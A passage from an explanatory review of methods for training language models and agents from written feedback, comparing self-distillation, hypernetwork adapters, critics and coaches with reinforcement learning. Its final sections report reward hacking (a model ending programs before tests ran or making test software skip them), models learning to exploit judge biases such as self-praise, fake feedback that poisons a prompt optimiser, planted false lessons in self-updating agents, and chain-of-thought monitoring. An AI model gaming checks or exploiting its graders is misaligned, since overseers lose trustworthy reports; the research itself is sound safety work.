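Summaries were almost no better than scores alone, while the median harness from the editor with raw traces beat the best harness from the editors with summaries or scores alone. This is probably because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter. If a harness stores the wrong example early on, the error may appear many steps later, and the editor needs the original record to trace the error back to that example.

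The accuracies were measured on the same tasks that guided the search, so they overstate how well the harnesses would do on new tasks. On separate test tasks, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier method. The ablation also tested only one kind of summary and one strong editor. A better summary might have kept the useful details, and a weaker editor might have struggled to use the full logs. The small model in the TRACE experiments, for example, did better with a short statement of the violated requirement than with the full text of the feedback.

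Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less clear. *AT-AT* (2026) improves an agent's tools from its traces. Its editor did worse with only a digest of the traces, but the researchers had also removed an instruction to look for general improvements, so either change could have caused the drop. When Dumitrescu and colleagues removed ReAPO's tools for examining results, a GPT-5 editor remained competitive on public benchmarks but fell far behind on companies' own workflows. They suggest that GPT-5's existing knowledge of the public benchmarks made up for the missing details, in which case tests on familiar benchmarks understate the value of logs.

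### What editing text can't fix

Logs quickly become too long for a model to read at once. One evaluation in the Meta-Harness experiments can produce 10 million tokens, whereas GEPA and TextGrad work with roughly 8,000 to 15,000 per step. Meta-Harness's editor searches its folder instead, and typically opened 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. Notes for use during a task are harder to manage because the model has to read them each time. Reflexion keeps only the most recent ones. *Closing the Feedback Loop* explains that old lessons can mislead an agent when conditions change, but if the agent deletes them, it has to learn them again when the earlier conditions return.

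Lessons may also fit the training tasks too closely. In *p1* (2026), GEPA left two small Qwen models near their starting accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks, and its prompts tended to include details specific to the training questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, but much of the gain came from formatting rather than better mathematics. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in the expected form, such as an exact value instead of a decimal. This formatting is useful if another program reads the answers.

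*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gave a model many attempts at each task to test whether a better harness lets it solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. On 100 legal cases, a harness optimised with Meta-Harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. The share of cases it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%, so most of the improvement came from cases it could already solve some of the time. With the optimised harness, the small model beat a 120-billion-parameter model using the original harness by 16 points on one attempt, but was 4 points behind when both had 64 attempts.

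The answer is different when the harness gives the model new information. One HotpotQA question required knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model was evidently able to use the page all along. But on hard HotpotQA questions overall, Kim and colleagues found almost no increase in the share of questions solved at least once, and a larger model still performed better.

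### vSFT: turning notes into weight changes

Even good notes only help if the model follows them, and agents often fail to. A method from November 2026 still learns from written feedback but converts it into changes to the model's weights. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT* (verbally supervised fine-tuning), use a second network, a *hypernetwork*, that reads text and outputs an adapter, a small set of changes to the agent's weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

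W′ = W + α · B · A

where α is a scaling constant, and A and B are narrow matrices that the hypernetwork writes. Their product has a rank of only 8, so they need far fewer numbers than W.

Training the hypernetwork requires examples of notes that led to success. Wen and colleagues first ran an agent with Reflexion and kept its successful attempts, together with the instructions and notes it had in its prompt. They then moved those texts from the agent's prompt to the hypernetwork's input, and trained the hypernetwork to minimise

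L(φ) = −average of log π_θ+h(c)( a | q )

φ stands for the hypernetwork's parameters, c for the instructions and notes, h(c) for the adapter it produces from them, q for the task and the history so far, and a for the next action in the successful attempt. The loss is low when the adapted agent chooses the same actions without seeing the notes.

On a new task, the method works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork turns the instructions and any notes into an adapter.
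2. The adapted agent attempts the task.
3. If it fails, a supervisor reads the log and writes a reflection on the mistake and a reusable skill. The supervisor can be the same model or a stronger one.
4. The hypernetwork produces a new adapter that includes these notes, and the agent tries again, up to ten times in total.

The original weights never change, because each adapter replaces the last one. Self-distillation can also update a model while it searches for a solution, but it has to compute gradients, whereas a trained hypernetwork needs only the notes as input.

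Wen and colleagues tested vSFT with a 4-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3-4B, on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates, which for ALFWorld are averages over familiar and unfamiliar settings.

| Method | Attempts allowed | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 1 | 57.2% | 18.8% |
| vSFT | 1 | 64.7% | 24.5% |
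| GRPO | 1 | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents | 1 | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Reflexion | 10 | 78.8% | 30.8% |
| vSFT | 10 | 92.7% | 49.0% |
| Reflexion, stronger supervisor | 10 | 83.5% | 44.8% |
| vSFT, stronger supervisor | 10 | 96.7% | 59.8% |

vSFT outperforms Reflexion by a wide margin with either supervisor. Part of this lead may come from the hypernetwork's training on these environments, which Reflexion doesn't have. But when Wen and colleagues combined Reflexion with ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 83.1% on ALFWorld, well below vSFT's 92.7%.

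vSFT beats GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 8.7 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop, but only when it can retry after a failure. On a single attempt, it is far behind. Giving GRPO's agent nine attempts at each ALFWorld task raised its success rate to only 85.8%, so retries alone don't explain vSFT's lead there. Wen and colleagues report no such test for WebShop, where a single attempt by GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, slightly beat vSFT's ten. Retrying also requires a reliable signal that an attempt has failed and the ability to start again, and a real customer might not accept nine wrong purchases.

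vSFT is much cheaper to train. Collecting the hypernetwork's examples took 10,712 rollouts on ALFWorld and 86,533 on WebShop, between 4% and 10% of what GRPO used. Wen and colleagues also merged the adapters from many solved tasks into one, which improved the agent's first attempts on tasks it hadn't seen. Keeping a shared list of written lessons in the prompt barely helped, so some lessons may transfer better as weight changes than as text.

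Changing the weights can harm other abilities. An adapter made for ALFWorld lowered the agent's average score on a benchmark of long documents from 44.3 to 38.6, and its score on looking up values in a long list from 54.6 to 12.4. A developer can remove such an adapter as easily as a bad note, but can't read it to find out which lesson caused the damage.

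## How these methods compare with standard reinforcement learning

vSFT beats GRPO when it can try each task ten times, and loses when both get one attempt. Every comparison with standard reinforcement learning depends in this way on what the researchers hold fixed. Ideally, both methods start from the same model and get the same number of attempts, the same computing time, equally careful tuning, and feedback that costs about the same to obtain.

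Tuning alone can change a result a good deal. Hübotter and colleagues first chose one set of GRPO settings for all their science and tool-use tasks. With those settings, GRPO scored 56.7% on chemistry with Olmo3-7B, while SDPO, their self-distillation method, scored 80.0%. When they tuned GRPO for chemistry alone, its score rose to 67.7%, which cut SDPO's lead from 23 points to 12.

SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with more training. Averaged over the five tasks and two models, it was about 8 points after one hour and 3 to 4 points after five.

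These methods differ most in how much effort it takes to collect feedback. On programming tasks, error messages require almost no extra computation, because GRPO also has to run the tests. Human critiques, like those ILF uses, can be expensive, and a comparison that counts only the model's attempts leaves out this expense.

### One benchmark in three papers

Three papers compare SDPO with GRPO on the same 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, using the same model, Qwen3-8B.

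| | Hübotter and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.9% | 28.05% | – |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 45.61% | 40.5% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 47.33% | 46.7% |
| The paper's newer method | – | 49.62% (VPD) | 48.2% (DistIL) |
| SDPO's lead over GRPO | 7.6 points | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Length of training | 80 steps | 30 passes through the problems | 80 steps |
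| Answers per problem in the final test | 4 | 4 | 16 |

SDPO leads by about ten problems in the first column and two in the second. The lead shrinks mostly because GRPO scored 4.4 points higher in Li and colleagues' experiment than in Hübotter and colleagues', while SDPO scored 1.5 points lower. GRPO's higher score is unlikely to be due to chance, since its scores in Hübotter and colleagues' three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

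The testing method probably isn't the cause either. Agrawal and colleagues used the same training settings as Hübotter and colleagues and stopped at the same step. They sampled more answers in testing, with less randomness, but the two GRPO scores were still within a point of each other.

Li and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the benchmark, while Hübotter and colleagues trained for 80 steps. With 32 problems per step, one pass takes about four steps, so Li and colleagues trained for about 120 steps. Extra training helps the slower method more, and GRPO was the slower method in Hübotter and colleagues' experiment.

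GRPO may also have learned more from each batch in Li and colleagues' runs. They list a setting for code under which the model makes 32 small updates per batch of problems. Hübotter and colleagues used the same setting for SDPO on code, but they list GRPO's settings only for the science and tool-use tasks, where its standard version made four updates per batch. If they also used four for code, their GRPO made far fewer updates per batch than Li and colleagues' did. Nobody has tested how much this or the longer training contributes.

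SDPO's lead after 80 steps looks real, since a group with a competing method also found it. But it may mostly reflect faster learning, and the lead could be much smaller if both methods were trained until they stopped improving. The lead also depends on the measure. When Agrawal and colleagues counted individual tests passed instead of whole problems solved, SDPO led by 4.3 points (64.3% to 60.0%).

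Agreement between papers can also be less informative than it looks. Agrawal and colleagues reran SDPO on the science questions but evidently copied their GRPO scores from Hübotter and colleagues, since those scores match to the decimal in every subject.

### Reading error messages without training on them

GRPO never showed the model an error message in these experiments, but nothing about a scalar reward requires this. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLEF*, let a model read the feedback and still trained it on a single number. The name stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback. One training run goes as follows:

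1. The model reads a contest problem and writes a program.
2. The environment runs the program on a few public tests. If any test fails, the error messages and test results go into the conversation, and the model writes another program.
3. This repeats several times.
4. A larger set of private tests checks the final program, and the whole run gets a pass-or-fail reward.

The training algorithm, PPO, treats the error message as part of the input, like the problem statement, and updates the model using only the reward. A model that ignores the message and repeats its mistake gets no reward, so training encourages it to learn to use the message. SDPO instead relies on the model's existing ability to understand the message.

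Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Both models outperformed earlier systems while using about a tenth as many samples. Before this work, even leading models struggled to do better by revising a program than by writing new ones independently. The trained models used feedback effectively over several attempts.

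Reading feedback also makes a pass-or-fail reward less sparse. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of first attempts, and fixes 10% of its failed programs when it can see the error message. A run with one attempt and, if needed, one revision then succeeds 11.8% of the time. The chance that eight such runs all fail is 37%, compared with 72% for 16 independent attempts, which require at least as many programs.

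This is the strongest case for standard methods, because it shows that a model can benefit from detailed feedback without a new training objective. But a model trained this way may still need the feedback when people use it. That is fine for a coding agent that can run tests, but not for a model that has to answer immediately. Song and colleagues' two-turn experiments with GRPO suggest that what the model learns doesn't reliably carry over to first attempts.

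The published results don't show whether RLEF or SDPO works better, since they use different models and problems. A fair test would give both methods the same error messages and score the first attempt and the revisions.

### Search agents that don't learn from a better teacher

Self-distillation has worked poorly for agents that search for information. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia (*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*). The self-teacher's prompt contained a successful attempt at the same question, including the passages retrieved in that attempt.

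The self-teacher was often better than the student, but the student didn't catch up. The student's success rate stayed near zero for much of training. It fell into set patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question. Yang and colleagues call this failure *decoding collapse*. The collapse reinforced itself because the method needs a successful attempt to show the teacher, and a failing student produces few.

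One cause is that the teacher has already seen what the student still has to find. In an example from the paper, the question is whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles. In the successful attempt, the model makes one search, gets three passages that are all about Stark, and correctly answers "Jonathan Stark". A teacher that has read this attempt knows the answer, but the attempt doesn't show how to find out about Leconte. Feng and colleagues' analysis of self-distillation predicts this problem, since training can't pass on advice that depends on information the student lacks.

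A teacher that follows the student slowly made training more stable. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained 3-billion-parameter model | 11.4% |
| Self-distillation with a slow-moving teacher | 20.6% |
| Distillation from a 7-billion-parameter model | 27.4% |
| GRPO | 34.8% |
| GRPO, then distillation from the 7-billion-parameter model | 28.7% |
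| The 7-billion-parameter model itself | 30.4% |

The student trained with GRPO ended up better than the larger model, so further distillation from that model made it worse. Adding a successful attempt to the larger model's prompt made its student learn less. Training on the self-distillation and GRPO losses together also lowered performance.

Searching may not be the only reason for these results. The student was a base model without instruction tuning, and Li and colleagues found that self-distillation collapses on base models even without searching. The worst results also came from a teacher that shared the student's latest parameters, a setup that had already failed in Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments. The gap between 20.6% and 34.8% is better evidence against self-distillation for search, but an experiment with an instruction-tuned model would be more convincing.

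### Errors that don't explain themselves

When the student never succeeds at a hard task, SDPO's teacher may have only error messages to work with. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by allowing only one attempt per problem, so the teacher never had another attempt to learn from. SDPO then improved very little.

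In one task, Manufactoria, the model uses an unfamiliar language to write programs that must accept or reject tapes of coloured symbols. A test result might show that a program wrongly rejected the tape GBRBR, which contains the required pattern BRBR. This proves that the program is wrong, but the model still has to work out which rule caused the rejection.

Their method, RESD, has the model do this before the teacher gives advice:

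1. After a failed attempt, the model reads the attempt and the feedback, then writes a *reflection* on what went wrong and how to avoid it.
2. It adds reusable lessons to a *playbook*, which it keeps throughout training. It also marks which existing lessons helped or misled it, and the method deletes those that did more harm than good.
3. If an attempt succeeds, the method saves it for later use.
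4. The teacher's prompt contains the reflection, the playbook, the feedback, the attempt and any saved solution. The student then learns from the teacher as in SDPO.

On the BRBR problem, the first program referred to a state that didn't exist and passed no tests. The second, written after a reflection on this error, passed 84% but rejected tapes that began with a symbol outside the pattern. The third passed 96% but got stuck in a loop when the tape ran out, and the fourth passed every test. A pass-or-fail reward would have been 0 for the first three programs.

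The table shows the share of new problems solved. In the two simulation tasks, the model writes code that predicts how objects bounce. In the financial task, it labels items in company reports.

| Method | Manufactoria | Bouncing objects, easy | Bouncing objects, medium | Financial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 39.28% |
| SDPO | 0.95% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 40.93% |
| SDPO, also learning from its successes | 0.57% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 50.25% |
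| RESD | 35.80% | 4.25% | 7.25% | 53.66% |

The gain on Manufactoria is very large, although the simulation tasks remained mostly unsolved. SDPO learned something from the raw errors, raising the share of individual tests passed on Manufactoria from 25% to 38%, but this rarely led to a complete solution. RESD reached 77%. It reached 51% without reflections and about 60% without the playbook or the saved solutions, so the reflections matter most but don't explain the whole gain.

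Zhang and colleagues also compared RESD with GRPO, which made eight attempts per problem where RESD made one. RESD improved faster at first, but its results were less stable, and on the easier simulation task its performance declined after about 60 steps. Counting only attempts also makes RESD look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the count leaves out the reflections and lessons the model has to write. The comparison is most relevant when running an attempt takes far more resources than generating text.

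### Tasks without an automatic check

No program can test whether a travel guide is well written, so developers often have a language model score such answers against a list of criteria, and then train on the score. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with having the same model write advice based on the same criteria.

In one example, a user asks for a chapter about Morocco, and the answer calls the country, its food and its culture "amazing". A judge would score the answer from 1 to 10. The coach instead recommends varied, specific descriptions over repeated superlatives, and self-distillation uses this advice as its feedback. The coach has to write advice that would also help with similar tasks. Giving the teacher this advice worked better than giving it the raw critique or the criteria.

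The coach's advice should help most once the answers are already good. If two answers both score 9, GRPO treats them the same, but the coach can still give different advice on each. Ye and colleagues calculate that the advice can carry over 5,000 times as many bits as the score, though they acknowledge that this is an upper limit.

They trained two models on 7,500 real user requests. In the results below, each model's untrained version served as its judge or coach.

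| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GRPO | Coach | Olmo3-7B, untrained | GRPO | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requests of the same kind | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| ArenaHard 2.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

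When GPT-4o served as the judge for GRPO and as the coach for the other method, the coached models also won nine of ten comparisons. These are good controls because both methods used the same feedback model and criteria. GRPO improved more than the coached models on a sample of the training requests but less on new requests, which suggests that some of what it learned only helped it score well with the judge on the training requests.

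The main weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the criteria for the training requests and graded every test. A student that learns the criteria from the coach's advice may only be learning to produce responses that GPT-4o grades highly. Ye and colleagues report that a stronger grader gave consistent results, which makes this less worrying, but the experiments had no human judges.

A reward can also be used to train the coach, which writes advice for another model. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) rewarded a coach when a model solved a mathematics problem after reading its advice. The trained coach also gave better advice on text-based games and on following instructions. The model could see the advice while writing the scored answers, so the scores show that the coach improved but don't show whether the model could retain the lessons.

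### Noisy rewards and biased advice

An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. GRPO's advantages are roughly unbiased estimates of how much an answer contributes to the expected reward, but with few attempts they are very noisy. SDPO's advantages vary less, but they come from the model's own reading of the feedback. If the model consistently misreads a certain kind of error, more attempts won't correct it. For an average of n estimates,

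expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose adding a check for empty lists raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 15%. We can estimate this gain from rewards by making n attempts with the check and n without it, then subtracting the success rates. The typical error is √(0.2175/n), which is 16 percentage points for n = 8, about three times the gain itself. A teacher that has read the error message might always estimate the gain at 2 points instead of 5, an error of 3 points that asking again doesn't reduce. The estimate from rewards becomes more accurate than the teacher's only after about 240 attempts of each kind.

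In this example, the teacher at least treats the check as helpful. Bias does more harm when it reverses the direction of an update, as in Agrawal and colleagues' example, where moving towards a better teacher made the bad answer more likely. GRPO also has some bias, because it caps large updates. Even without the cap, it would be unbiased only with respect to the reward it receives, which may be a poor measure of what people want.

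The formula fits several of these experiments, in which self-distillation did better early in training and GRPO later narrowed the gap or was more stable. It favours rewards when attempts take little compute, the check is accurate, the model already succeeds fairly often, and there is time for long training. Competition mathematics often meets these conditions, and GRPO did best on it in Li and colleagues' experiments. Rewards are also safer for base models.

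Written feedback is more valuable when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, or when success is rare, provided that it identifies the fault and the model can interpret it. This is why GEPA could beat GRPO with far fewer attempts on tasks where one sentence of advice fixed a recurring mistake. On open-ended tasks, the reward loses much of its advantage over written feedback because it comes from a judge's score, which is also a biased opinion.

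Simple ways of combining the two signals have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried three on LiveCodeBench. Adding the two losses barely improved on SDPO alone, and adding the two advantages scored 47.0%, slightly less than SDPO. The third used the reward to set whether a token's probability rose or fell, and the teacher to set by how much. It scored 44.9%, less than either signal alone. On science questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding the advantages scored 58.8%, far below GRPO's 69.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the teacher's advantages, which have no upper limit, overwhelm the reward's.

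Using the signals at different times may work better, as it did in VPD. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with RESD while successes are rare, then switching to GRPO once groups of attempts regularly include successes. They haven't tested the switch.

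## Wrong feedback, gamed feedback and human oversight

While OpenAI was training a reasoning model on programming tasks, the model learned to end a program before all the tests had run, or to raise an error that made the testing software skip tests. The reward counted both tricks as success, and they soon spread to nearly every training environment. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) calls this *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A critic that reads the log can flag such a trick even when the score is perfect.

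The main safety argument for learning from words is that feedback can address how a model reached a result. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* already made this argument for the revision method. A second argument is that people can read critiques, prompts and lists of lessons, and remove bad ones before a model learns from them. But people can't tell from the model's weights what it then learned, and no experiment seems to have measured whether such audits catch more problems than audits of scores. Experiments have tested a third argument, that experts who explain their judgements need to make fewer of them.

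### Getting more from each expert judgement

On tasks without an automatic check, developers often train on a *proxy reward*, the score of a model that stands in for an expert. The policy eventually finds answers that the proxy likes and the expert doesn't. The proxy is *over-optimised* when its scores keep rising while the expert's fall. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, deal with this by repeating four steps:

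1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect the expert's comments on the policy's latest answers.
4. Update the proxy with these comments and continue training.

They tried this with Qwen3-8B writing 1,000-word short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for the first experiment of an AI alignment research project. Each model also served as its own proxy. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised those scores by 39 points on stories and 18 on plans. The table shows how much of this gain each kind of proxy achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

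| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Grading instructions rewritten from comments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on comments, smaller budget | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on comments, larger budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the instructions didn't help on the research plans, where the proxy that was never updated did slightly better. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks, and the fine-tuned proxies were robust enough for the researchers to update them at fixed intervals without watching for over-optimisation.

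The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. Proxies that learned from comments alone did as well as proxies that also saw the scores. A proxy that learned only from scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps in every round, even with as many judgements as the larger budget allowed. Part of this large difference may come from the output format, because the score-only proxy outputs a number directly, while the others write an assessment first, which may make them harder to game.

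Ye and Benton also derive a rough test of whether a proxy is worth training on. For one small step of size η,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η · E[ R_expert · A_proxy ]

where R_expert is the expert's score for an answer and A_proxy is the proxy's advantage for the same answer. The change is positive if the two tend to prefer the same answers to a question. Measuring this agreement well takes about a thousand expert judgements, and it declines as training changes the answers. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though the agreement was still positive.

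The study used no human experts, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Opus, the expert model, both wrote the comments and measured success, so a result of 100% means that Opus scored the policy as highly as one trained directly on Opus's scores. If the policy learned Opus's biases, that would count as an improvement.

### Critics that spoil correct answers

Xu and colleagues' guarantee for learning from language assumes feedback that is right on average. Critics often fall short of this, and their mistakes cost more as the model they advise gets better. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, model repeated revision with two probabilities. Let f be the chance that a critique leads the model to fix a wrong answer, and b the chance that it leads the model to spoil a right one. If a share p of the answers is right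 before a round of revision, the share afterwards is

p_new = p · (1 − b) + (1 − p) · f

If each round of critique corrects a fraction f of a model's wrong answers and makes a fraction b of its right answers wrong, its accuracy settles at f / (f + b) over many rounds. One hypothetical critic in the paper has f = 0.15 and b = 0.3, so accuracy settles at one third. In one round, this critic would raise one model's accuracy from 10% to 20.5% but lower another's from 50% to 42.5%.

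Something similar happened when GPT-4o criticised programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, on the short exercises of MBPP+. Revisions based on its critiques fixed 17% of the wrong programs and broke 5% of the right ones. But there were three and a half times as many right programs as wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.5%, and to 74.6% after five rounds. The formula predicts a decline to about 76%.

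How a critic phrases its doubts may matter too. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?", but none when given critiques of its reasoning that didn't claim the answer was wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a strong model can stick to sound reasoning when the critic gives it something specific to check.

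Tests of a critic can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge whose verdicts matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Training critics by what their advice achieves

It is hard to say directly whether a critique is good, but easy to check whether it helps. Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, trains a critic on this basis. The critic reads a programming problem and a draft, and writes critique c. A second model, which doesn't change, revises the draft into program y. Training maximises

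J(θ) = E[ R(y) ]

where θ stands for the critic's parameters and R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Random early critiques rarely lead to a success, so the critic first learns to imitate critiques that a model wrote with the test results in view. It then improves through GRPO, with several critiques of the same draft as the group.

The next table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's success rates with different critics. The second column gives the share of all programs that were right before revision and wrong after it.

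| Critic | CodeContests, one round | Spoiled in that round | CodeContests, five rounds | MBPP+, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder itself | 8.4% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 74.6% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 0.9% | 16.2% | 78.7% |

In the first round, CTRL's critic led to about as many fixes as GPT-4o's critiques did, so its advantage came from breaking fewer correct programs. It also helped a stronger model, raising GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did worse after one critique from the trained critic (33.4%) than after one from the same critic before training (35.4%).

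In the first round, an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder matched the trained critic's 11.8% when it could read the test results before writing its critique. CTRL is therefore most useful where tests are available during training but not afterwards. *Critique-RL* (2025) warns that critics trained on outcomes can still become too cautious, leaving errors alone, or too aggressive, spoiling correct answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiques a stronger one, which trains only on critiques that lead it to a correct revision and meet written criteria. The criteria are meant to exclude vague critiques that happen to precede a correct answer.

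A critic can also fall behind the model it advises. Early in training, an agent makes crude mistakes, and general hints help. Later mistakes are subtler, and the old hints become redundant or misleading. *No More Stale Feedback* therefore trains the critic and the agent together. Both learn from the agent's revised attempts, but the critic's reward depends on the improvement from score s₁ to score s₂:

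r_critic = ln( (1 − s₁ + 0.1) / (1 − s₂ + 0.1) )

The critic receives a reward of 0.29 for raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for raising one from 0.10 to 0.15. The reward therefore favors finding the last small faults in a good attempt. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter agent. SciWorld consists of simulated science experiments, and DeepSearch consists of questions that require searching.

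| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Critic frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic trained with the agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

A frozen critic was worse than none on two of the four tasks. The paper attributes this to stale advice, but the frozen critic apparently had no training, so it may have been a poor critic from the start. The training curve for WebShop is better evidence of staleness, because the agent with the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later.

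All these critics learn from a score for the revised attempt. *No More Stale Feedback* acknowledges that if that score is wrong, the critic may learn to give advice that exploits the scorer, and the agent will follow it.

### Learning to please the judge

To find out how a model exploits a biased judge, researchers need to know what the bias is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one deliberately. Their judge scored answers against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature:

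biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions. Each training run used one bias.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. Self-praise did the most damage, and training with the judge that rewarded it left the model with lower scores than before training on two tests. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. On a test of following instructions, the three scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

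The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already associated with good answers. On the instruction dataset, early answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, and the model began to exploit this bias at about step 116. Answers containing self-praise were less likely to be good, and exploitation began only at about step 478. A biased judge could therefore look safe in a short trial run.

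Another judge may not detect the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained on the instruction dataset to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the ordinary judge.

In these experiments the judge returned only a score. There seems to be no comparable test of a model learning from a biased critic's written feedback. Written feedback could make exploitation easier, because a critic that explains its verdicts also reveals what it rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example from prompt optimisation. The optimiser identified terms the judge rewarded, then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them. The score rose, although the passage added nothing. A person reading the new prompt could have spotted this immediately, but it is harder to spot such a change in a model's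 weights.

Developers can also look for weaknesses in the criteria before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a language model write poor answers that score well, then revises the criteria to catch their defects, and repeats this several times. Policies trained on the revised criteria did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method still relies on a language model to confirm that an answer is poor, so that model's errors can end up in the criteria.

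### Feedback from outsiders

Logs contain web pages, emails and users' messages, and anyone can write text that looks like feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues tested this on the prompt optimiser TextGrad in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025). GPT-4.1 answered the requests and rewrote the prompt, and the genuine feedback was a helpfulness score. The researchers measured how often the system complied with harmful requests it hadn't seen, and took the highest rate reached during optimisation.

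| What the attacker could do | Increase in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Send harmful requests | −2 points |
| Add fake feedback to the requests | 23 points |
| Add fake feedback to a tenth of the data | 10 points |
| Add fake feedback, with untrusted text marked as such | 7 points |
| Control the real score | 48 points |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness, because the optimiser responded by making the prompt more careful. Fake feedback reversed this, even though the attacker had no access to the real scores. Marking the untrusted text removed most of the effect. When the score measured correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful requests alone raised compliance by 18 points.

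The corrupted prompts contained fairly open instructions to refuse less, so a reviewer would probably have caught them. Review is harder when an agent updates its own notes after every task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an outsider can plant a false lesson through ordinary use, and that the agent may store it, retrieve it in later sessions and reinforce it each time. Zhao and colleagues' experiment changed only a prompt, so it doesn't show how much damage fake feedback would do if a method such as self-distillation trained it into the weights.

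### Criticising visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. For the two tricks that OpenAI's model discovered, a GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. If the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, the obvious next step is to criticise the plan and train the model not to write such plans.

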